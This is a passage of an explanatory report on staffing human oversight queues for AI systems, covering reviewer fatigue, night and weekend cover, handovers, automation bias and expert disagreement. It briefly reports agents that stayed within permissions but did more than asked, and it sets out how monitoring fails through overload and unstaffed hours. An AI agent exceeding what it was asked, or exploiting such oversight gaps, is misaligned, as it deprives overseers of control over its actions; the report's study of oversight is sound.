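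The simulation had ten tasks a minute and five reviewers, who could each finish 1.2 tasks a minute, or six in total (the paper mistakenly gives 7.5). Drift began after an average of 20 minutes without it, lasted about five minutes, and doubled the penalty for the AI's errors.

| Escalation threshold | Average cost | Severe errors | Average tasks waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
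| Responds to backlog | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Responds to backlog and drift | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

The fixed threshold that did so badly was a weak baseline. It sent the five reviewers so few tasks, with an average of 0.22 among them, that they were idle about 96% of the time. If the costs are per minute, as the model's parameters suggest, a fixed threshold that escalated half of all tasks would have cost roughly 22, less than any of the three. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much money a flexible threshold saves. The last two rows are more informative about drift. Responding to it nearly halved severe errors but cut the cost by less than 4%.

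Wang and Rachev calculate how many tasks people must review, averaged over good and bad periods, to keep the AI's errors within a safety limit. If that number exceeds what the reviewers can finish, the queue grows without end or the company breaches the limit, whatever threshold it sets for escalating tasks. The only remedies are more reviewers or fewer tasks.

A queue may still build up a long backlog even when its average load is within capacity. Suppose the three reviewers from the earlier example, who can finish 18 cases an hour, receive 12 an hour normally and 30 during drift. If the AI drifts a fifth of the time, the average is 15.6 an hour and the queue is stable. Yet a five-hour drift would leave 60 cases waiting, and the team would need another ten hours of normal load to clear them.

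The model optimistically assumes that the software always detects when the AI has drifted and that reviewers never make mistakes or get tired. In practice, a company may find out about drift only from the cases its monitor missed. Wang and Rachev suggest adding reviewer fatigue in future work.

### When more review means less safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The test set is 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions scoring at or above a threshold went to a single simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

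The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the floor at the 65th review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
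|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating 64% to 72% of actions. This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The labels are one person's judgment. To estimate how far reviewers might disagree about risk, Turan had an AI model label the actions as three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The personas agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

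The result also depends on the order of the work. Reviewing harmless actions early leaves less attention for dangerous ones later. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end could only help, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. Managers can reorder a moderation queue this way, but an agent waiting for permission usually needs an answer immediately. Adding reviewers also helps: under the same assumptions, five people with a capacity of 25 each could share all 125 actions and miss no dangerous ones.

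The Claude Code test gives the falling curve some support. Testers' block rate started at about 17% and dropped by about 70% after 50 prompts. That is close to the 80% fall that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer, although Turan's reviewer starts at 100%.

The two models conflict on how to respond when an AI drifts. Wang and Rachev would send reviewers more cases, but on Turan's assumptions the extra cases could make reviewers miss more of the dangerous ones. The right choice probably depends on how much spare capacity the team has when the drift begins. A moderate surge that a team at 60% utilisation can handle would overload a team at 95%.

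### What each remedy gives up

Better filtering reduces the number of cases people have to review. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

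If people review every flagged image, they would have 48% fewer to review. In the earlier example, the queue would fall from 12 cases an hour to about six, and two reviewers would keep the mean wait to 3.7 minutes, slightly less than with three reviewers at the original rate. Working time could fall by less than 48%, because the false alarms that a better filter removes may be the easy ones. If those took five minutes each, compared with an average of ten across all cases, removing 48% of cases would remove only 24% of the work.

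Extra reviewers also can't correct a filter's misses, because they never receive those images. In OpenAI's published tests, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The classifier could find "roughly the same number" overall as the old tool and still do worse for one group, though the comparison doesn't show whether it did. Organisations using the classifier still need reviewers, since those that want free access must have a way to review and report flagged content, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

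Suppressing repeated alerts is a simpler kind of filtering. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient that year. Suppressing those repeats would have saved them a lot of clicking, but it would also have removed the 12% that they didn't override.

Anthropic has made automated review the default for many Claude Code users. In the test Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. The testers did far worse, but when review is automated, users lose a chance to notice commands that are safe but not what they wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

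Raising the threshold when reviewers are busy keeps waits short, but two identical cases can then be treated differently because one arrived at a busy time. If the Portuguese conversation about pesticide had scored just above the usual threshold, nobody would have read it on a busy night. A raised threshold can also hide understaffing, since the queue stays short however many cases the software holds back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before anything visibly fails. Managers should therefore count the cases that fall between the normal threshold and the raised one. In some settings, the software could pause those cases instead of letting them through, which is safer but makes users wait.

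Adding reviewers shortens waits and spreads the tiring work, but much of the money pays for idle time. The four reviewers in the example are busy only half the time, which keeps the mean wait under a minute and leaves room for a surge but looks wasteful in a budget. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. Hiring and rotation will do little for reviewers who miss most of the dangerous cases even when fresh, as the Claude Code testers did. A manager can check for this by comparing results on planted test cases from the first and last hours of a shift. If reviewers do badly in both, extra staff with the same training and screens will shorten the wait but make the same mistakes.

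## What happens at night, at weekends and when shifts change?

Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night, all week, takes 4.2 employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works 40. If a fifth of their paid time goes to leave and training, it takes 4.2 / 0.8, or 5.25. Four reviewers could keep the mean wait under a minute at 12 cases an hour, but a company would have to employ 21 people to have four on duty at all times.

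### Why specialist cover lapses first

Keeping a specialist on duty around the clock takes as many people as keeping a generalist on duty, but the specialist usually has much less work. Suppose a monitor sends a company's chemists 14 cases a week, each taking half an hour. For round-the-clock cover, the company must pay 5.25 chemists for 210 hours a week, and they spend only seven of those hours reviewing cases. A manager who has to save money will probably cut the night chemist first, because the saving is large and every case still gets a reviewer of some kind.

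Cases also wait longer when teams are small. With ten-minute cases and 50% utilisation, the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of 0.9 minutes for a team of four, 3.3 minutes for a team of two and ten minutes for one person. A company that halves its night staff because half as many cases arrive will therefore have longer waits at night.

Hospitals have the same problem at night, when emergency physicians may have fewer specialists to consult, according to *Emergency Department Patient Satisfaction Scores Are Lower*. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, trainees interpreted urgent scans overnight and consultants checked their reports later. The consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 reports (14.5%). In 56 cases, nearly three a night, the difference was enough to alter the patient's care. Consultants also disagree with one another, so the lack of a consultant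 on duty doesn't explain all of these discrepancies.

The advantage of the later check is that a consultant sees even the scans that the trainee thought were simple. Similarly, an AI company could have its chemists read the chemistry cases that generalists closed overnight. That would catch some mistakes by morning, though too late to prevent an attack that happened before then.

Some hospitals pay for specialists at night instead. *Update on establishing and managing an overnight emergency radiology division* (Scheinfeld and Dym, 2021) describes overnight cover by fully qualified radiologists as increasingly common. It recommends shifts of nine or ten hours and suggests hiring natural night owls.

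### Are reviewers less accurate at night?

Radiology has evidence on this because a second radiologist can read the same scan later. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study by Hanna and colleagues (2018) of 2.9 million examinations from a company that interprets scans remotely. Second readings and internal checks found 4,294 major discrepancies (serious disagreements with the first reading), a rate of about 0.15%. On average, these errors came nine hours into a shift, and they peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

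The difference in volume is weak evidence of fatigue, because a shift with more examinations has more chances of an error. If every examination carried the same small risk, the mean volume of shifts with an error would be roughly the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. The standard deviation was 60, which gives:

68 + 60² / 68 ≈ 121

Hanna and colleagues found almost exactly that, so their figures don't suggest that radiologists were less accurate per scan on busy shifts. Error counts for each hour also have to be divided by the number of scans read in that hour, because radiologists who read more scans will make more errors even if their accuracy is constant.

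A much smaller study in the same review, by Ruutiainen and colleagues, avoids this problem by reporting rates. It covered 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees made major errors in 2% of the reports they wrote in the last two hours of a shift and 1% of those they wrote earlier. But if most of their shifts ended at about the same time, the study can't separate the effect of long hours from that of the time of day.

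Direct comparisons of day and night give mixed results. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, another review, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. For MRI and for CT scans of blood vessels, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight rate was about half again as high as the daytime rate, but the difference was only eight major discrepancies per 10,000 scans.

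Patel and colleagues found a larger absolute difference among 32 fellows, who had completed their general radiology training. The fellows made errors that affected later care in 2% of body CT scans by day and 3% by night, according to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) notes that they had at least 11 hours off beforehand, so short breaks between shifts are an unlikely explanation. The fellows may still have slept badly during the day.

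At another hospital, junior radiologists' reports needed slightly fewer corrections at night, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* suggests two reasons. The radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day, and the hospital gave them 24 hours' rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, a study of 2,947 ankle X-rays, found more discrepancies in the evening and possibly after midnight, and suggests that a lighter workload might be the cause. The two studies therefore suggest the same explanation for opposite results. Neither isolates the effect of workload, since the first combined a lighter load with extra rest and the second had no data on how long each doctor had been working.

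Weekends may affect error rates more than nights do. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study by Ivanovic and colleagues of errors in reading brain and spine scans. The odds of a diagnostic error were 1.69 times as high for scans read at weekends, and 1.27 times as high on shifts with more scans. Emergency and inpatient scans had no higher odds of error, which makes it less likely that sicker patients explain the weekend result. Weekend staff could still differ from weekday staff in experience or in how often they read such scans.

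If radiology is a guide, a rested chemist would judge cases somewhat worse at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. but would still be well worth having. The absolute differences in radiology errors probably understate the risk to an oversight queue, because the averages combine difficult scans with many normal ones that are easy to read.

### The last hour of a shift

Reviewers near the end of a shift also have a reason to avoid long cases. Chan (2018) found in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* that emergency physicians accepted fewer patients as the end of their shift approached. They also spent less time on the patients they did accept, and those patients' care cost more. A doctor who wants to leave might order several tests at once or admit a patient to hospital instead of waiting to see whether the patient improves.

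To test whether these effects come from the shift or the hour, Chan compares doctors at different distances from the end of their shifts at the same time of day. If every shift ended at 7 a.m., nobody could separate the wish to go home from tiredness at dawn or a change in the kind of patient arriving. But the shifts are staggered, so at 11 p.m. one doctor may be about to leave while another has six hours left. Both face the same waiting room, so a difference between them is much more likely to come from the schedule.

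The title calls slacking off efficient because a doctor who accepts fewer patients late in a shift has fewer to rush. Forcing reviewers to take new cases until their final minute could therefore make a queue look productive while the late cases got poor decisions. Overlapping shifts are better because the incoming reviewer can take the new cases while the outgoing one finishes the old ones.

Emergency doctors also tended to pick younger, healthier patients with clearer complaints later in their shifts, according to *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*. Doctors differed in which patients they picked, but not overnight, when the only doctor on duty had to see everyone. In an oversight queue, software can assign the cases so that reviewers don't choose them. But reviewers can still get rid of a difficult case by closing it too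 quickly or escalating it unnecessarily, so managers should compare how often each happens in the last hour of a shift with how often it happens earlier.

The effect on care may vary with local habits. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* discusses a fall in imaging later in doctors' shifts, perhaps because they would leave before the results arrived. The study couldn't separate the effect of time in the shift from that of workload, because it recorded the order in which doctors took on patients but not how close the doctors were to the end of their shifts.

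### What gets lost in a handover

Every overlap or shift change creates another risk, which is that the next reviewer doesn't learn what the last one knew. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a remedy in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Between 2011 and 2013, nine children's medicine training programmes in the United States and Canada introduced a standard way for trainee doctors to hand over patients, with both a spoken and a written part. The Hospitalist's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* explains its mnemonic, I-PASS:

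- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened so far.
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and how to respond.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before, according to The Hospitalist.

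The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so anything else that improved over those months could account for part of the fall. The programme also combined the mnemonic with communication training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so an organisation that copied only the mnemonic might get a much smaller benefit. A stronger test would introduce the whole programme at hospitals in a random order and compare them with those still waiting.

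The method would transfer easily to an oversight queue. Suppose the reviewer of the pesticide conversation goes off duty while waiting for the chemist to answer. She would tell her replacement that the case may be a chemical attack, summarise the user's questions and his pest-control story, and say that the chemist has not replied. She would also explain what to do if the user starts writing again. Her replacement would then repeat this back, so she could notice if he had taken in the pest-control story but missed the underground station.

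A checklist helps only when people know they are handing something over. OpenAI's teams in the Hugging Face incident were not handing over a case, so they needed a searchable shared record.

### Attackers and the night shift

Security teams face attackers who may prefer to work at night. In CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of an increase in high-impact ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, on holidays and weekends. They had seen such attacks as recently as that year's Fourth of July holiday. A follow-up in November 2021, CISA's *Reminder for Critical Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats During Holidays*, advised organisations to write down in advance what to do and whom to contact.

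More recent data suggest that the time of day matters more than the day of the week. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on 661 cases that the security company handled, found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Sophos defines business hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, which is 50 of the week's 168 hours, so about 70% of attacks would fall outside them by chance. Hour for hour, ransomware was about three times as likely outside business hours. It was spread almost evenly across the days of the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. In a larger set of attacks going back to 2023, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is a sixth of the day.

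Attackers may choose these hours because fewer people are watching, or they may be working a normal day in another time zone. Sophos's data could also exaggerate the pattern, because the company may never hear of daytime attacks that a customer's own staff stop early.

Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) shows a different pattern for weekends. In this survey, 52% of reported ransomware attacks fell on a weekend or holiday, although weekends make up only 29% of days. Sophos is probably the better guide to timing because it used its own investigations rather than respondents' reports. Both companies sell security services and benefit when customers worry about unmonitored hours.

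Most security centres have someone on duty at all hours. The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% operated around the clock. Its respondents most often said that it takes ten people to run a centre. At 5.25 people per seat, ten people can keep fewer than two seats filled, even if they do no other work. Semperis found that 78% of organisations with a centre cut its staffing by at least half at weekends and holidays, and 6% left it empty. The most common reason was employees' work-life balance, but 29% hadn't expected an attack. In the previous year's survey, Semperis' *2024 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2024), 96% of organisations said their centres ran around the clock with some combination of internal and external staff. A centre described this way may therefore have only one junior analyst on duty, with nobody to escalate to.

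The dates in the Hugging Face incident suggest that AI companies should look at their own weekend cover. The June alert that did not stop the tests came on a Saturday. The outage that was misdiagnosed fell on the Sunday of the Fourth of July weekend, and the tests were finally halted on a later Sunday that month. This may be coincidence, but colleagues who have the missing information are harder to reach on a Sunday.

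### Four ways to cover the empty hours

A company that needs a chemist at 3 a.m. on a Saturday can pay for a night shift, hire in several time zones, wake someone up, or have its software hold everything until Monday.

| Arrangement | Chemists needed | When a chemist reads the case |
|---|---|---|
| Night and weekend shifts | 5.25 | Within minutes |
| Sites in several time zones | At least 5.25 | Within minutes, if a site works weekends |
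| Weekday chemists who take turns on call | About 4 or 5, to keep the rota bearable | After the page wakes one of them |
| Pause until the chemist's next working day | 1.25 | 54 hours later |

Only night shifts have been studied much. Some studies measure accuracy, and others look at how to divide the night. A "casino shift" splits the night into two six-hour shifts so that each doctor can sleep for some of the time between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. Johnston, Goss and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Casino-Shifts on Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, note that casino shifts have improved doctors' well-being but that there is little evidence on the quality of care.

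*Using the Natural Experiment Study Design* tested a modified version on patients who arrived between 5 a.m. and 8 a.m. They stayed an average of 209 minutes when an extra early-morning doctor was present and 250 minutes when that doctor was absent. The difference was not significant, but with only 63 visits, the study can't rule out a benefit. Its data are compatible with stays anywhere from an hour and a half shorter to slightly longer.

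Sites in different time zones let everyone work during the day, but someone still has to work weekends. Three sites that each work eight hours a day from Monday to Friday cover only 120 of the week's 168 hours. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 14% of respondents described their security centres as working across time zones. The arrangement is therefore practical for some organisations, but the survey doesn't show that its reviewers make better decisions than a night shift would. Other centres pay an outside company to watch alerts outside office hours and escalate to internal staff, who may be asleep. Hospitals have also used remote nurses to watch for alerts.

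On-call specialists suit rare cases. With 14 chemistry cases a week spread evenly, about ten would arrive outside office hours, so the chemist on call might lose sleep on most nights. At two a week, the rota would be much easier to bear. On-call cover also depends on a first-line reviewer who recognises that a case needs a chemist and is willing to wake one. If chemists complain about false alarms, reviewers will hesitate to page them, and the company may mistake the lack of pages for a lack of cases. OpenAI's 30-minute target for responding to severe alerts doesn't address this hesitation, because it only limits the delay after a page.

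The cheapest arrangement is a safe default, which stops the activity until a qualified person is available. It is worthwhile when:

chance that the danger is real × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

Suppose that stopping an AI agent from Saturday to Monday costs $5,000 and would prevent $1 million of damage if the danger were real. The company should then pause the agent whenever the chance that the danger is real is above one in 200. If an on-call specialist could settle the case in half an hour, the pause might cost only $50 and would be worthwhile at any chance above one in 20,000. Pausing and on-call review therefore work better together, because faster review makes each pause cheaper and lets the company act on weaker suspicions.

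Safe defaults have limits. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do damage, so its designers have to decide in advance where it can stop. An attacker could disrupt the service by triggering false alarms on a Friday night. Some cases have no safe default. For example, suspending a chatbot account doesn't restrain a user who is planning to shoot someone, so such cases need a qualified person quickly at any hour.

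There is little evidence about on-call review and automatic pauses, but a company could collect its own by planting chemistry test cases at random hours, including the early hours of Sunday. It could record how long each case waited for a chemist, whether the software paused the activity in the meantime, and whether the verdict was right.

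## Do more expert reviewers make better decisions?

Paying a chemist to review cases at 3 a.m. makes sense only if the chemist makes better decisions than a generalist would. In an oversight queue, both would often see the software's opinion before forming their own, so any comparison has to account for how that opinion influences them. The clearest experiments on this come from breast radiology.

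### Experience and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the AI was right | Scans rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
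|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists beat the least experienced by less than three percentage points when the suggestion was right, and by about 26 points when it was wrong. But even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion.

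These percentages may not carry over to clinics. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Dratsch and colleagues also had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so they couldn't tell how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Ten readers are too few to compare newcomers with veterans reliably, but the result confirms that long experience doesn't make people immune to automation bias.

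The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers cleared 21% without its help and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such scan, on which the AI gave three areas suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may also simply have become less willing to call anything cancer in the second round, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women on these two sets of scans.

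Experience may protect better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans with a false AI finding, the inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% once they saw the AI's marks, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so one very experienced reader who was unusually reluctant to change ratings could account for much of the difference.

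### Who benefits from AI help?

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers' experience predicts how AI help affects them, using 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates in front of them. Their error was the distance between their estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

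AI help affected individual radiologists very differently. It cut the error by an average of 0.47 points in the half who benefited more and raised it by 0.36 in the other half. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. A model that combined the three did no better. The radiologists it predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others improved by 0.09.

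This is compatible with the mammogram results because Yu and colleagues averaged over all the AI's predictions, most of which were good. About 176,000 predictions were within 20 points of the reference, and on these the AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. Only 371 predictions were off by more than 80 points, but on these the AI increased the radiologists' error by 16.8 points. If experienced radiologists resist only the worst predictions, their advantage would barely affect the average.

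Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. A company choosing reviewers should therefore look for people who are accurate when using the AI, rather than people whose accuracy it improves most.

A careless test could easily mistake a recovery from bad luck for a benefit from AI. Suppose a manager tests 20 reviewers, gives the ten worst an AI assistant and tests them again on the same cases. They will probably improve even if the assistant is useless, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Yu and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to benefit more.

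These experiments used AI tools that mark an image or give a number. Newer research is still divided on whether seniority matters. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review that pools earlier studies, found that junior doctors with AI were less accurate than senior doctors with AI, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic physicians who had help from language models, the technology behind chatbots. The benefit did not differ significantly by seniority, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and it included no junior doctors.

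### Separating skill from the threshold for acting

A reviewer who escalates many cases may be good at spotting danger or just quick to worry. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 similar cases, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Cases escalated | Dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 200 | 96 | 4 |
| Cara | 200 | 80 | 20 |

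Ana and Ben could be equally skilled, with Ben more cautious. Cara must be less skilled than Ana, because she escalated 80 more cases than Ana but had twice as many misses. If she could rank cases as well as Ana does, she would have had fewer misses.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this logic to 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. The comparison is fair only if every radiologist gets a similar mix of patients. Assignment in these departments is close to random because it depends largely on which radiologist is available when the patient arrives. As a check, Chan and colleagues found that patient characteristics that strongly predicted missed pneumonia did little to predict which radiologist a patient would get.

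In the study, a miss was a case where a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia and the patient came back with that diagnosis within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist with a low diagnosis rate (the 10th percentile) to one with a high rate (the 90th) raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. If all the radiologists had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would have missed less of it. Instead they missed more, which means many of them resembled Cara.

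Chan and colleagues explain this by the cost of each mistake. In their statistical model, the average radiologist considers a missed pneumonia 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Such a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever:

probability of pneumonia × 6.71 > probability of no pneumonia

This means diagnosing pneumonia whenever its probability is above about 13%. A skilled radiologist can confidently judge that most healthy patients fall below that threshold. A less skilled radiologist is unsure about more of the healthy patients and so sensibly diagnoses pneumonia more often, but also misses more patients who have it because he or she doesn't recognize the signs.

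In the model, giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same view of how serious each kind of error is would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% but would not significantly change the variation in miss rates. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more comes directly from the data.

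A manager who knows only the escalation rates could make matters worse. Suppose Cara's manager notices that she escalates far more cases than Ana and tells her to match Ana's rate. Cara will close the cases that worry her least, and since she ranks cases poorly, some of those will be dangerous. For the radiologists, Chan and colleagues estimate that a single threshold for everyone would do more harm than good, because it would prevent some unnecessary diagnoses but cause additional misses, which are worse. A threshold adjusted to each radiologist's skill would help only slightly.

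Improving skill would help much more. Having two radiologists combine their judgments on each X-ray would close up to 35% of the gap between current and perfect results. This is an upper limit because it assumes the two make independent mistakes.

An oversight queue that gives each case to the next free reviewer also assigns cases almost at random, so an AI company could make the same comparison within each queue. But the company would have no equivalent of the ten-day follow-up.

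### Judging what an AI has written

Unlike radiologists, who judge images, reviewers at AI companies mostly read text, and a chatbot's text can be fluent and wrong. Most comparisons of expert and lay readers come from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions. They found AI answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate about as valid as doctors' answers, and many were inclined to follow the bad advice.

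*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small later study, suggests that lay readers still struggle to judge AI answers. Its ten lay participants rated every AI model favourably, with little difference between them. For ChatGPT, the answers that five physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the lay readers to understand. A reviewer who judges answers by clarity would therefore sometimes prefer the worse one.

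Among people with some training, expertise has a less regular effect. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert look for factual errors in answers to questions about medicines. They reported errors in these shares of the 70 chatbot answers and 70 physicians' answers:

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with errors | Physicians' answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
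| Beginner | 46% | 6% |
| Advanced | 33% | 7% |
| Expert | 56% | 17% |

The expert reported the most errors in both columns. That could reflect greater skill, a lower threshold for calling something an error, or both, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. The advanced evaluator reported fewer chatbot errors than the beginner, so reported errors didn't consistently increase with training. But all three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, so they agreed much more about which answer was better than about whether an answer contained a mistake.

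Experts can also need time to find the errors in fluent text. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI models wrote legal judgments for an exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments looked valid even to the expert jury at first glance. On closer reading, none was at once consistent, logically sound and based on the right law, and some cited statutes that don't exist. A lawyer with forty seconds per case might miss these errors. Controlled comparisons of expert and novice reviewers are harder to find for code, where running a program can often show who was right.

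Even experts who read carefully may miss errors. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, after planting errors in it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct output. After seeing the AI's ratings, they revised 21% of their own when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so for the most part it neither misled nor helped them.

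### When experts disagree with one another

If two qualified reviewers would decide a case differently, the outcome depends on which of them is free. Such disagreement is common in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians, found substantial agreement overall, but the worst disagreements often concerned answers that were broadly plausible but left something unstated, such as when to seek emergency care. Escalated cases are probably like this, because software can settle the obvious ones.

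Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to simulated users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute practice session, but only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more where mistakes could be fatal. On a five-point scale, they typically disagreed by 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points on those that risked punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit disorder.

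Interviews explained part of the disagreement. When scoring how clearly a response conveyed an AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 96% of the cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a response 4 out of 5, the stricter one gave it 2. Both had read the responses correctly but disagreed about what an AI ought to do, so averaging their scores gives a 3 that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

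Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much better agreement by asking narrower questions. Six clinicians, three per conversation, rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of them suicidal. They filled in a 30-item form instead of scoring broad qualities. The form covered, for example, whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.77, compared with an overall figure of 0.15 for the psychiatrists on the same scale.

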